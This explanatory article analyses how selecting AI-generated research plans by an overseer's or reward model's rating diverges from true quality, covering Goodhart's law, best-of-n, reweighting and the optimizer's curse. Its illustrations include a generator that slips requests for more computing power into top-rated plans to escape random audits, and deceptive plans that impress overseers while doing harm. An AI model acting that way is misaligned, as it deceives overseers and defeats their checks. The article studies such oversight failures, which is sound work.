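# Selecting plans by an overseer's rating: when the rating departs from true quality

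## Rated plans and the objective behind them

Selection by rating is a way to get good work from a source whose work varies in quality. The selector collects many candidates, scores each one, and acts on the one with the highest score. Grant agencies do this with proposals, and employers do it with applicants. AI developers do it on a much larger scale, because a language model can produce a thousand answers where a person would write one, and because people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. But the score is only correlated with the quality the selector wants, and a strong enough preference for high scores can favour candidates that score well without being good.

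Suppose an AI generates a large number of research plans. An overseer (a person, a committee, or a model standing in for either) reads and scores each plan, and a laboratory carries out the one with the highest score. The overseer wants that plan to be the best of the set, or close to it, and wants to know whether searching through ten times as many plans would find a better one. Both outcomes depend on the errors in the scores, especially those of the highest-scoring plans.

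### Quality, rating and residual

Let V be a plan's true quality, meaning how well it serves the objective the overseer cares about, whether or not anyone can measure that. Let U be the overseer's rating of the plan. The residual, X = U − V, is the error in the rating. A plan worth 6 that the overseer rates 9 has a residual of 3, and a plan worth 8 that the overseer rates 7 has a residual of −1. Selecting the plan with the higher rating therefore picks the first, even though the second is better.

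The difference between U and V is meaningful only if they share a scale, so they are usually rescaled first. For example, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted every score in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* so that the unoptimized model's outputs averaged zero. Those outputs form the starting distribution, meaning the plans a generator produces before any selection.

Splitting a rating U into quality V and error X is a modelling choice. Any two numbers have a difference, so writing U = V + X assumes nothing until we make claims about X. An overseer with a weakness for confident prose responds to features of the plan, only some of which matter to quality, and X is the difference between the resulting score and V. The overseer does not first perceive V and then add noise to it. We could instead work with U and V directly and ask how good plans are, on average, at each rating.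 Most of the mathematical work keeps the split because it helps in studying how large the errors get and whether they are related to quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses the same split and calls X the "discrepancy".

The correlation between U and V measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely the two follow a straight line across the whole starting distribution. Most plans in that distribution are ordinary, so U and V can be highly correlated overall and still differ widely for the few plans at the top. Suppose an overseer scores 9,990 plans out of 10,000 exactly right and rates ten plans of average quality five standard deviations above the mean. The correlation is still about 0.99, but the laboratory will almost certainly carry out an average plan.

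A distribution's tail is the part far from its centre, where the extreme values lie. A light tail falls off at least as fast as an exponential, so extreme values are very rare, while a heavy tail falls off more slowly, so they are more common.

### Ratings from a trained model

A reward model can rate far more plans than a committee could read. It is a neural network that developers train on comparisons (this answer is better than that one) to predict which outputs an overseer prefers. It gives each output a single number, which can serve as a plan's rating.

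Reinforcement learning from human feedback goes further and uses that number to train the generator. The generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the generator to make high-scoring outputs more probable.

A reward model adds a second source of error. Gao and colleagues distinguish the mismatch between a reward model and the labels people gave from the mismatch between those labels and what people actually intended. The residual X is the sum of the two. Better training on more comparisons can reduce the first mismatch but not the second, because a reward model that matches the labels perfectly also reproduces the overseer's mistakes.

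### Three models of selection

The simplest way to formalise "choosing highly rated plans" is with a threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model a decision-maker who permits all states whose measured value reaches some cut-off, and no others. For rated plans, this means keeping all those with U ≥ t. Raising t raises the selection pressure, which is how strongly the choice favours high ratings. Majka and El-Mhamdi also use a threshold, because it specifies which plans are kept without specifying how anyone found them.

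Best-of-n, which is closer to what developers do, draws n plans from the starting distribution and keeps the one with the highest rating. Let u be a plan's percentile by rating, from 0 to 1. The selected plan falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so best-of-n multiplies the starting probability of a plan at percentile u by the derivative of uⁿ, which is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Plans in the top percentiles become nearly n times as likely, and plans in the bottom half are almost never selected once n exceeds about ten.

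The third model multiplies the starting probability of every plan by e^(λU), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. At λ = 0 nothing changes, and as λ grows, each extra point of rating multiplies a plan's odds by a larger factor. Explaining where this formula comes from requires a measure of how far selection has moved the distribution.

The usual measure is KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For a starting distribution p and a selected distribution q,

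KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) ),

which is the average, over the selected plans, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made them. It is zero when selection changes nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A threshold that a fraction α of plans can pass makes each survivor 1/α times likelier, so its KL divergence is log(1/α). For best-of-n one averages log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the winners. That gives log n plus (n − 1) times the winners' average of log u, which is −1/n, and so the total is

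log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000 this comes to about 5.9 nats. Increasing n sixtyfold to 60,000, the largest search that Gao and colleagues ran, adds about four nats, for a total of about 10.

The formula is an upper bound on the divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) corrected earlier work that had treated it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the generator is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws, which is a safe assumption for long research plans.

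If true quality V is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in the starting distribution, no selection method with a KL divergence of K from that distribution can raise average quality by more than σ√(2K). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove this cap in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, in a model of learning from comparisons. Choosing the best of 1,000 plans has a divergence of 5.9 nats, which caps the gain at about 3.4 standard deviations. An overseer who could see V directly would gain about 3.2 on average, so best-of-n is close to the most that the divergence allows, but an overseer who sees only the rating U will gain less.

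Now the reweighting. Developers who train a generator against a reward model often add a penalty for straying from the starting distribution, so that training aims for the highest value of

average rating under q − (1/λ)·KL(q‖p).

The distribution that achieves it is exactly the one with weights e^(λU). *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. Let Z be the average of e^(λU) over the starting distribution, and p_λ the reweighted distribution. Substituting the definition of p_λ turns the objective into

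(1/λ)·log Z − (1/λ)·KL(q‖p_λ).

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals p_λ. So a unique optimum exists, provided Z is finite. Z is always finite for a finite set of plans, but it can be infinite for an idealised rating with a heavy upper tail.

| Model of selection | Factor applied to a plan's starting probability | More pressure means | KL divergence |
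|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1/α if U ≥ t, otherwise 0 | higher t, smaller α | log(1/α) |
| Best-of-n | n·uⁿ⁻¹ | larger n | at most log n − (n − 1)/n |
| Reweighting | e^(λU)/Z | larger λ | λ·(average U after selection) − log Z |

The models are closely related. Keeping the top thousandth of plans gives a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the original distribution, while taking the best of a thousand gives 5.9, because the best of a thousand sometimes falls outside the top thousandth. Both methods depend only on the order of the ratings. Reweighting also depends on their size, so an overseer who stretches the top of the scale changes only the result of reweighting. Even so, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-n and reweighting approach each other as outputs get longer, when n grows exponentially with length.

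A hybrid called soft best-of-n connects best-of-n to the reweighted distribution. It draws n plans and then picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λU). Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, note that a very large λ turns this into ordinary best-of-n. If λ is fixed and n grows, the hybrid approaches the reweighted distribution instead. For bounded ratings, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) puts the relative difference in average rating at order 1/n. The hybrid is useful in practice because nobody can sample exactly from a language model's reweighted distribution. Khalaf and colleagues point out that this would require summing over every possible continuation of the text.

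All three models select plans only by their ratings, and this shared property matters more than their differences. Among plans with the same rating, selection doesn't change the generator's mix of good and bad. The average V after selection is therefore a weighted average of the mean quality at each rating, and the weight shifts toward the highest ratings as pressure rises. Whether pressure helps depends on how good the highest-rated plans are.

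In practice, training may not reach the reweighted distribution, and some of its divergence may come from changes unrelated to the rating. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation, and they advise against using KL to compare methods.

### Goodhart's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He stated it in "Problems of Monetary Management", a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia's bibliography of its publications lists that paper as the first reference to the law. Central banks trying to control inflation at the time tended to choose, as an intermediate target, the measure of the money supply that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down,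 and in most countries the breakdown was worst for the measure the central bank had chosen. Goodhart concluded that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called this a humorous, throwaway line based on only limited empirical observation.

The familiar wording is more sweeping: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, following a formulation Keith Hoskin had published the year before.

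Goodhart's law is too sweeping as a theory of rated plans, because some ratings stay useful under any amount of selection. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the rating and true quality. The law also covers several different mechanisms, four of which Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish.

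Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise along with quality. If the overseer marks more generously on some days than on others, the winning plan is probably a good one that was also rated on a generous day. Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure as the goal plus normally distributed noise, and they hold that the effect "cannot be avoided" with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, by Bayesian reasoning. These claims are compatible because the top score will overstate the plan's quality, but an overseer who knows how noisy the scores are can calculate the average overstatement and subtract it.

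Extremal Goodhart is harder to correct for than regressional Goodhart, because selection reaches plans unlike those on which anyone checked the rating. Among ordinary plans, more detail may mean more careful thought, but no laboratory could follow the most detailed plan in a million. The assumed relationship between rating and quality may have been too simple all along, like a straight line fitted to a curve, or a different relationship may hold at the extreme. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

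Causal Goodhart comes from intervening on the rating's causes. Careful researchers write good plans and also cite a lot of earlier work, but if a laboratory instructs its generator to add citations, the ratings will rise and the plans will be no better. Gao and colleagues also call it causal Goodhart when a reward model learns to favour long answers because length and quality share a cause, and selection then yields answers that are longer but not better. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for interventions. On their definitions, telling the generator to write longer plans is a causal failure, while picking long plans from a fixed set is a regressional or extremal one.

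Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. For example, a generator that wants more computing power could add a request for it only to the plans it expects the overseer to rate highest. The problem Goodhart's central banks faced was closer to this and to causal Goodhart than to noise, because people changed their behaviour in response to the target. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of the adversarial case, the agent chooses its own measure after seeing the overseer's. That measure correlates with the agent's goal only among the states the overseer selects, and not across all possible states, so an overseer who audited a random sample of plans would find nothing wrong.

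## The gap, the shortfall and the decline in true quality

An overseer who says that a rating "stopped working" under heavy selection could mean any of three things. The ratings of the selected plans may overstate their quality by a growing margin. The selected plans may fall increasingly short of the quality the overseer could have got with a perfect rating. Or the selected plans may be getting worse. People often treat these as one complaint, although evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

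The gap is the average residual X among the selected plans, which measures how much the rating U overstates their true quality V. The shortfall is the quality missed by selecting on U instead of V, measured as the difference in average V between the two selections at equal selection pressure. A decline is a fall in the average V of the selected plans as selection pressure rises. Researchers call this overoptimisation when the rating keeps rising while V falls.

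Equal pressure means the same n for best-of-n and the same surviving fraction for a threshold. For reweighting by e^(λU), the same λ need not mean equal pressure, because λ multiplies the rating and so depends on its units. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) compares the reweighted distributions for the true reward and for the rating. If we compared them at the same λ, an overseer who doubled every score would seem to do better than one who selected on quality itself. If we compare them at the same KL divergence, the shortfall is never negative.

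### Gaps without losses, and losses without gaps

Suppose an overseer rates every plan five points too high, so that U = V + 5. The gap is 5 both before and after selection, however many plans the laboratory compares. The plans are still ranked correctly, so the shortfall is zero. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses the same kind of example to show that a rating can be numerically wrong and still harmless, because best-of-n cannot produce a systematic decline when the error is constant.

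Now suppose the overseer doubles every score, so that U = 2V. Each plan's residual then equals its quality. The gap therefore grows whenever selection finds better plans, even though the overseer again ranks the plans correctly and the laboratory loses nothing.

The gap is therefore meaningful only when the rating is on the same scale as quality. Wahi warns against using the gap to compare unrelated benchmarks without calibration, and recommends also reporting the rating and the quality separately. Subtracting the gap that existed before selection separates the rating's original bias from whatever selection added. This corrects for an overseer who adds five points to every score, but not for one who doubles every score.

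The shortfall can grow even when there is no gap. Suppose a plan earns one point for being feasible and one for addressing a useful question, and that half of all plans meet each criterion, independently of the other. The overseer can judge only feasibility, so each plan's rating is its feasibility score plus half a point for the question. Plans rated 1.5 have an average true quality of 1.5, and plans rated 0.5 average 0.5, so the gap stays at zero under any amount of selection. But the best of ten plans by rating has an average true quality of 1.50, while the best of ten by true quality averages 1.94. The overseer makes no systematic error, but the shortfall arises because the rating doesn't reflect whether a plan's question is useful.

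Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, studies a loss similar to the shortfall. It is the value of the best output minus the average value of the outputs a generator produces after training on a different objective, with both values measured by the objective that matters. For a finite set of outputs, this loss is positive once training is strong enough, unless the two objectives agree on the best output. A shortfall therefore need not keep growing as selection gets stronger. A rating that ranks ordinary plans in the wrong order but puts the best plan first will produce some shortfall under moderate selection and almost none under extreme selection.

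If selecting harder by rating lowers average true quality, both the gap and the shortfall must grow. The gap grows because selecting harder by rating never lowers the average rating, and the shortfall grows because selecting harder by quality never lowers average quality. A growing gap or a growing shortfall does not imply a decline, and neither implies the other. The overseer who doubles every score has a growing gap with no shortfall, the overseer who judges only feasibility has a growing shortfall with no gap, and quality declines in neither case.

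Wahi reports a case from production in which a revised prompt led a language model to adopt an AI judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of the model's rationales that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while its precision at identifying defects neither improved nor declined. The pass rate and precision measure different things, so subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful gap.

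Wahi shows that if the residuals of all plans lie within a range of width M, any selected distribution with KL divergence K from the starting distribution can change the gap by at most M√(K/2). This is a weak guarantee. The gap can never change by more than M anyway, so the bound adds information only when K is below 2, which for best-of-n means about 19 plans or fewer. The bound also limits only the overstatement, so the shortfall can be large even when the gap is small, as the feasibility example shows.

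### The covariance rule

Under reweighting, one formula gives the direction of both the gap and the average quality. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It has the same sign as their correlation, but it also depends on how widely each varies.

Let g be any numerical property of a plan, and let E_λ denote an average over plans after reweighting by e^(λU). Then

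E_λ[g] = E₀[g·e^(λU)] / E₀[e^(λU)].

Raising λ slightly changes the numerator at the rate E₀[g·U·e^(λU)] and the denominator at the rate E₀[U·e^(λU)]. The quotient rule then gives

d/dλ E_λ[g] = E_λ[gU] − E_λ[g]·E_λ[U] = Cov_λ(g, U).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any bounded g. Their interest is in sycophancy, so their g is a measure of how far an answer endorses a user's false belief. For rated plans, the useful choices of g are quality, residual and the rating itself:

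- average quality changes at the rate Cov_λ(V, U);
- the gap changes at the rate Cov_λ(X, U);
- the average rating changes at the rate Var_λ(U), the variance of the rating.

Because U = V + X, the two covariances add up to the variance. A variance cannot be negative, so the average rating never falls. The covariances determine how much of each rating increase is real improvement and how much is error. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, states the rules for quality and for the gap as separate propositions. The paper is subtitled "Why the Gap Always Wins", but in its proposition the gap's growth depends on a positive covariance between error and score.

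| Relation among the plans now favoured | Cov(X, U) | Gap | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = V/2 | −Var(U) | falls | rises twice as fast as the rating |
| U = V + 5 | 0 | constant | rises as fast as the rating |
| U = 2V | ½·Var(U) | grows | rises half as fast as the rating |
| U and V uncorrelated | Var(U) | grows as fast as the rating | constant |
| U and V negatively correlated | more than Var(U) | grows faster than the rating | falls |

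The gap grows whenever the error and the rating have positive covariance. True quality falls only if that covariance exceeds the variance of the rating, which is a much stronger condition. A growing gap is therefore common, more so than a decline in quality.

All of these covariances are taken over the plans that selection currently favours. The correlation an overseer measures on a random sample is the one at λ = 0, and it determines only the direction of the initial change. Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive starting covariance guarantees an increase for all sufficiently small λ. *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a family of related reweightings, and its guarantee also holds only below some unspecified strength.

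The starting distribution does contain the answer for larger λ, but in a different covariance. Shapira and colleagues show that the total change in average quality between no selection and selection at strength λ is

E_λ[V] − E₀[V] = Cov₀(V, e^(λU)) / E₀[e^(λU)].

The covariance here is with e^(λU) rather than with U. At λ = 5, a plan rated one point higher counts about 148 times as much. A few very highly rated plans can therefore determine the sign of the expression, even if they had almost no effect on the ordinary correlation. To predict the effect of strong selection from a random sample, an overseer would need the sample to include enough of those plans.

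Selection can weaken the correlation between rating and quality without lowering quality. In one such case, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call "benign", the correlation among the surviving plans goes to zero as the threshold rises, while their average quality keeps climbing towards its maximum. This happens, for example, when quality and error are normally distributed and quality varies more than error. The survivors' ratings cluster just above the threshold, which leaves little variation in rating to correlate with quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising is useless for the true goal but causes no decline, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

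### The calibration curve

Best-of-n needs a different formula, because it responds only to the order of the ratings. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of plans at percentile u of the rating. This function is the calibration curve. A plan at percentile u wins with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the expected quality of the winner is

E[V after best-of-n] = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Khalaf and colleagues used this form in 2025, and Gui, Shao and colleagues built a fuller theory on it in *Whether or Where?* (2026). At n = 1 the formula gives the average of Q, and by n = 64 nearly half of winners come from the top 1% of ratings. As n grows, expected quality approaches the height of the curve at its right-hand end.

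Best-of-n shifts selection toward higher-rated plans, so it can lower average true quality only if the calibration curve falls somewhere. Raising a rating threshold lowers the average quality of the accepted plans exactly when the plans at the cut-off are better on average than those above it.

Under best-of-n, the curve uses only the order of the ratings, so the rating's scale affects the gap but not the shortfall or any decline in true quality.

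An overseer who knew the curve could replace each rating with the average quality at that rating. This would reduce the gap to zero under any selection from the same generator. The overseer would still select the same plans if the curve rises all the way, but if it turns down, the replacement reorders the plans and the laboratory gets better ones. The replacement cannot add information that is missing from the ratings. In the feasibility example, the shortfall remains even though the ratings already equal average quality.

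The curve depends on both the generator and the overseer. If developers train the generator further, the plans at the 99th percentile may differ, so the curve may change even if the overseer stays the same.

### Why best-of-n cannot add turning points

A calibration curve can turn several times. Gui and colleagues prove that as n increases, expected quality under best-of-n never has more turning points than the calibration curve does.

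The proof starts from the value of one more plan. Suppose the overseer holds the best of n plans and draws another. The newcomer matters only if it outranks the current winner, and it then changes quality by however much the curve rises or falls between the two percentiles. For any given percentile u to lie between them, all n earlier plans must fall below u and the newcomer above it. The probability of that is uⁿ(1 − u). Adding up all the small changes dQ in the curve, each with this weight, gives

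value of one more plan = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

The weight is greatest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of adding an eleventh plan depends mostly on the curve near the 91st percentile, and the effect of adding a 1,001st depends mostly on the curve near the 99.9th.

If a curve rises up to some percentile u* and falls after it, the value of one more plan is a gain from the rising part minus a loss from the falling part. Each time n increases by one, the weight at every percentile u is multiplied by u. This factor is at most u* on the rising part and more than u* on the falling part, so the gain shrinks faster than the loss. Once the loss exceeds the gain, it does so for every larger n. Expected quality therefore rises to one peak and then falls, or falls from the start. Rules that stop the search at the first extra plan that fails to help are also based on this result.

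For curves with more turns, Gui and colleagues use the argument behind Descartes' rule of signs, which limits a polynomial's positive roots to the number of sign changes in its coefficients. They treat the curve's increments as the coefficients. The proof also shows that for large enough n, expected quality moves in the same direction as the last stretch of the curve. A version of the theorem holds for a finite pool of scored plans. Any turn in the measured best-of-n results must have a matching turn in the pool's average quality by rank.

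However, best-of-n can fail to show a turning point that appears in the calibration curve. Wahi describes a generator with five possible outputs. The most common one makes up half of everything the generator produces, has a true value of 0, and gets the highest rating, 0.90. The calibration curve climbs to 0.9 across the lower half of the ratings, then drops to 0. Under best-of-n, the average true value falls from 0.31 with one draw to 0.18 with two, and keeps falling with more draws, because the worthless output is so common that even light selection favours it.

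Khalaf and colleagues had earlier made a stronger claim, that for any bounded true reward, expected quality under best-of-n follows one of four shapes: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, or steady decline. This list is complete when the calibration curve changes direction at most once, but not in general. Suppose plans are worth 1 if their ratings fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. Expected quality rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45, and then climbs towards 1. The proof wrongly applies a theorem about a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

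Extra turns could easily arise in practice when an overseer pools different kinds of task. Gui and colleagues point out that the curve for easy tasks may peak at one percentile and the curve for hard tasks at another, so the average curve has several turns even though each individual curve has only one. An overseer who stopped at the first peak of the pooled curve might miss a higher one.

### One deceptive plan in a hundred

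A small example shows the gap, the shortfall and the decline together. Suppose 49.5% of a generator's plans are good (V = 2), 49.5% are useless (V = 0), and the overseer rates all of these correctly (U = V). The remaining 1% are deceptive. They do harm (V = −3) but impress the overseer more than any good plan does (U = 3).

The rating seems to track true quality closely on a random sample. Average quality is 0.96 and the average rating is 1.02. The covariance of U and V is 0.911 and their variances are 1.030 and 1.148, so the correlation is 0.911/√(1.030 × 1.148), or about 0.84.

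With best-of-n, a deceptive plan wins whenever at least one turns up, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. A useless plan wins only if all n plans are useless, which has probability 0.495ⁿ. A good plan wins in all other cases. Expected quality is therefore

2(0.99ⁿ − 0.495ⁿ) − 3(1 − 0.99ⁿ) = 5·0.99ⁿ − 2·0.495ⁿ − 3,

and the expected rating is 3 − 0.99ⁿ − 2·0.495ⁿ, which rises at every step. For the shortfall, we also need the result of selecting on V. That is 2(1 − 0.505ⁿ) − 3·0.01ⁿ, because a search by true quality finds a good plan unless the draw contains none.

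| Plans compared | Expected rating | Expected quality | Gap | Quality if selected on V | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 1.41 | 0.12 | 1.49 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 1.70 | 0.29 | 1.93 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 2.09 | 1.52 | 0.57 | 2.00 | 0.48 |
| 24 | 2.21 | 0.93 | 1.29 | 2.00 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 2.63 | −1.17 | 3.80 | 2.00 | 3.17 |

The gap and the shortfall grow from the start, but expected true quality rises until n = 5 and falls with each plan added after that. Until n reaches 24, the laboratory still does better than it would by picking a plan at random. From n = 51, the winner does more harm than good on average. The winner's rating improves steadily throughout, so an overseer watching only the rating would not see the decline.

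The calibration curve explains the single peak. The curve is 0 up to percentile 0.495, 2 from there to 0.99, and −3 in the top 1%. (Plans with equal ratings take their places at random.) It goes up once and down once, so expected quality can have at most one peak. The value of one more plan is

2 × 0.505 × 0.495ⁿ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ,

which is positive exactly when 2ⁿ is less than 20.2. The fifth plan passes this test, since 2⁴ = 16, and the sixth fails it, since 2⁵ = 32. The search passes its best point so early because five draws nearly always include a good plan. After that there is little left to gain, while the chance of drawing a deceptive plan keeps growing.

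Reweighting gives the same pattern, and the covariance rule locates the peak. At λ = 0, Cov(V, U) is 0.911 and Cov(X, U) is 0.119, so quality and the gap both start to rise. Quality peaks at about 1.55 when λ is about 1.17. At that point good plans make up 86% of the reweighted distribution and deceptive ones less than 6%, and the correlation between rating and quality is exactly zero. By λ = 2 the correlation is −0.72, and Cov(X, U), at 0.69, exceeds Var(U), at 0.18, so quality is falling. The overseer's standards have not changed. The correlation reverses because the useless plans, which supplied most of the original correlation, have almost disappeared, leaving mainly good plans and deceptive ones.

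The size of the overseer's mistake also matters under reweighting. If deceptive plans scored 2.1 instead of 3, best-of-n would select as before, because they would still rank first. Reweighting would favour them much less, and true quality would reach a higher peak.

Making the deceptive plans rarer helps, but it does not change the limit. If one plan in a thousand is deceptive and the rest are split equally between good and useless, the correlation rises to 0.98, and expected quality under best-of-n peaks at 1.95 instead of 1.70. The peak moves only from n = 5 to n = 8, but the search does not become worse than a random choice until n = 225, instead of n = 24. With enough plans to choose from, the search still almost always selects a deceptive one, and expected quality approaches −3.

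## Normally distributed errors

The deceptive plans in that example hardly affected the correlation between rating and quality, yet they determined the outcome. This cannot happen if true quality V and the residual X are independent and normally distributed. The correlation an overseer measures on a random sample then reliably predicts the results of selection, however strong the selection is.

Suppose that V and X both average zero. The overseer sees only U = V + X and wants E[V | U = u], the average quality of plans rated u. Let k = Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)), and consider V − kU, the part of quality that k times the rating misses. Its covariance with U is Var(V) − k·(Var(V) + Var(X)), which is zero. Jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so V − kU averages zero at every rating, and therefore

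E[V | U = u] = u·Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

On average, a fraction k of each extra point of rating is quality and the rest is error, in proportion to their variances. If quality and error vary equally, plans rated 4 have an average quality of 2, and the other 2 points are error. k is also the square of ρ, the correlation between rating and quality.

The calibration curve rises everywhere, so neither a higher threshold nor a larger best-of-n search can lower average quality. Reweighting by e^(λU) shifts the mean of a normal distribution but doesn't change its variances or covariances, so by the covariance rule, average quality rises at a constant rate as λ increases.

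### The best of a thousand plans

Suppose true quality V has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the rating. The error then has a standard deviation of 0.75, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.25. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-rated of 1,000 plans has an expected rating of 1.25 × 3.24, or 4.05. Its expected quality is 64% of that, or about 2.59.

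| Plans compared | Winner's rating | Winner's quality | Gap | Quality if selected on V | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.92 | 1.23 | 0.69 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 4.05 | 2.59 | 1.46 | 3.24 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.08 | 3.89 | 2.19 | 4.86 | 0.97 |

However many plans the laboratory compares, the winner has ρ times the quality that a perfect rating would have found, so the laboratory loses a fifth of the possible gain. The winner's rating of 4.05 exceeds its true quality of 2.59 by 1.46 points. This is more than twice the loss caused by the errors, since perfect ratings would have found a plan only 0.65 points better.

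The laboratory can also make up for a noisy rating by comparing more plans. For large n, the best of n normal draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. Selecting on V therefore yields about √(2 log n), while selecting the best of m plans on U yields about ρ√(2 log m). These are equal when log m = (log n)/ρ², so matching n draws selected on quality takes roughly

m = n^(1/ρ²)

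draws selected on the rating. At a correlation of 0.8 the exponent is 1.56, and matching the best of 1,000 takes about 49,000 plans by this formula. The true number is nearer 23,000, because √(2 log n) is only the leading term. The formula does worse at low correlations and small n. At a correlation of 0.5, it puts the cost of matching the best of ten at 10,000 plans, when about 570 would do.

Gao and colleagues derive the same identity for E[V | U = u], allowing the means to differ from zero. They also show that it holds approximately for errors with other distributions, provided quality is normal and the errors are small and bounded. Among plans rated well above average, those whose true quality is slightly below the rating outnumber those whose quality is slightly above it, because better plans are rarer. The average quality of plans with a given high rating is therefore below that rating,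 even when the errors are symmetric.

If errors like these were a reward model's only fault, true quality would always rise with the rating. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward (the score they treated as the truth) rose and then fell. They infer that either the errors broke the identity's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved. They still attribute part of the gap between rating and quality to normal error. Under the normal model, the rating and the quality of the best of n both grow roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, but quality grows more slowly. Gao and colleagues suggest treating the difference between the two slopes as the amount of regressional Goodhart, and they attribute the later fall in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart.

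### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) had earlier described the same overstatement in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the recommended alternative tends to be worth less than its estimate, because an overestimate makes an alternative more likely to be chosen. If three alternatives are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. With 30 alternatives, the average error is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

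Disappointment shrinks as the alternatives' true values move further apart, because the choice then depends more on quality. After finding an error in their simulation for that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures. When the true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported, and the analyst picks the best alternative 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the analyst picks the best alternative 98% of the time.

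In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that, despite the name, the optimizer's decisions can be perfectly good, and the error is in the estimate of what they will deliver. Gelman's work concerned decision trees, in which an analyst picks the better-looking option in each of many situations and then averages over the situations to value the whole tree. The averaging does not cancel the errors, because selection has pushed all of them in the same direction. A laboratory that ran the top-rated plan in each of fifty fields and added up the ratings to justify its budget would overstate the total for the same reason.

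### Shrinking the ratings

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The overseer starts with a prior distribution for plan quality, describes how accurate the ratings are, and uses Bayes' rule to find each plan's average quality given its rating. When quality and error are normally distributed, this means multiplying every rating by k. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the ratings toward the mean. In the example above, the winner's rating falls from 4.05 to 2.59, and the expected gap disappears.

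Plans of quality v receive a rating of v on average, so the ratings are unbiased. They still need correcting, because the overseer knows a plan's rating and wants to know its quality, and plans rated u have an average quality of only ku.

If every plan's error has the same variance, shrinkage multiplies every rating by the same positive number, so the laboratory carries out the same plan and the shortfall is still 0.65. For a search of 1,000 plans, only more accurate ratings would reduce it.

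When error variances differ between options, shrinkage can also change which option is chosen. In *How much do you believe your results*, Eric Neyman imagines a government programme that tests 2,000 health interventions whose benefits have a standard deviation of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 in half of the trials and 3 in the other half. The right shrinkage factor is 1/2 for the precise trials and 1/10 for the noisy ones. The highest measured results all come from noisy trials, but after shrinkage the top ten almost certainly all come from precise ones.

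The best raw result will be around 10.3 and come from a noisy trial, but the intervention behind it is worth about 1.0 on average. The best result from a precise trial will be only about 4.6, but its intervention is worth about 2.3. Neyman adds that the intervention with the best precise result would probably still be better if the interventions in noisy trials were a standard deviation better on average.

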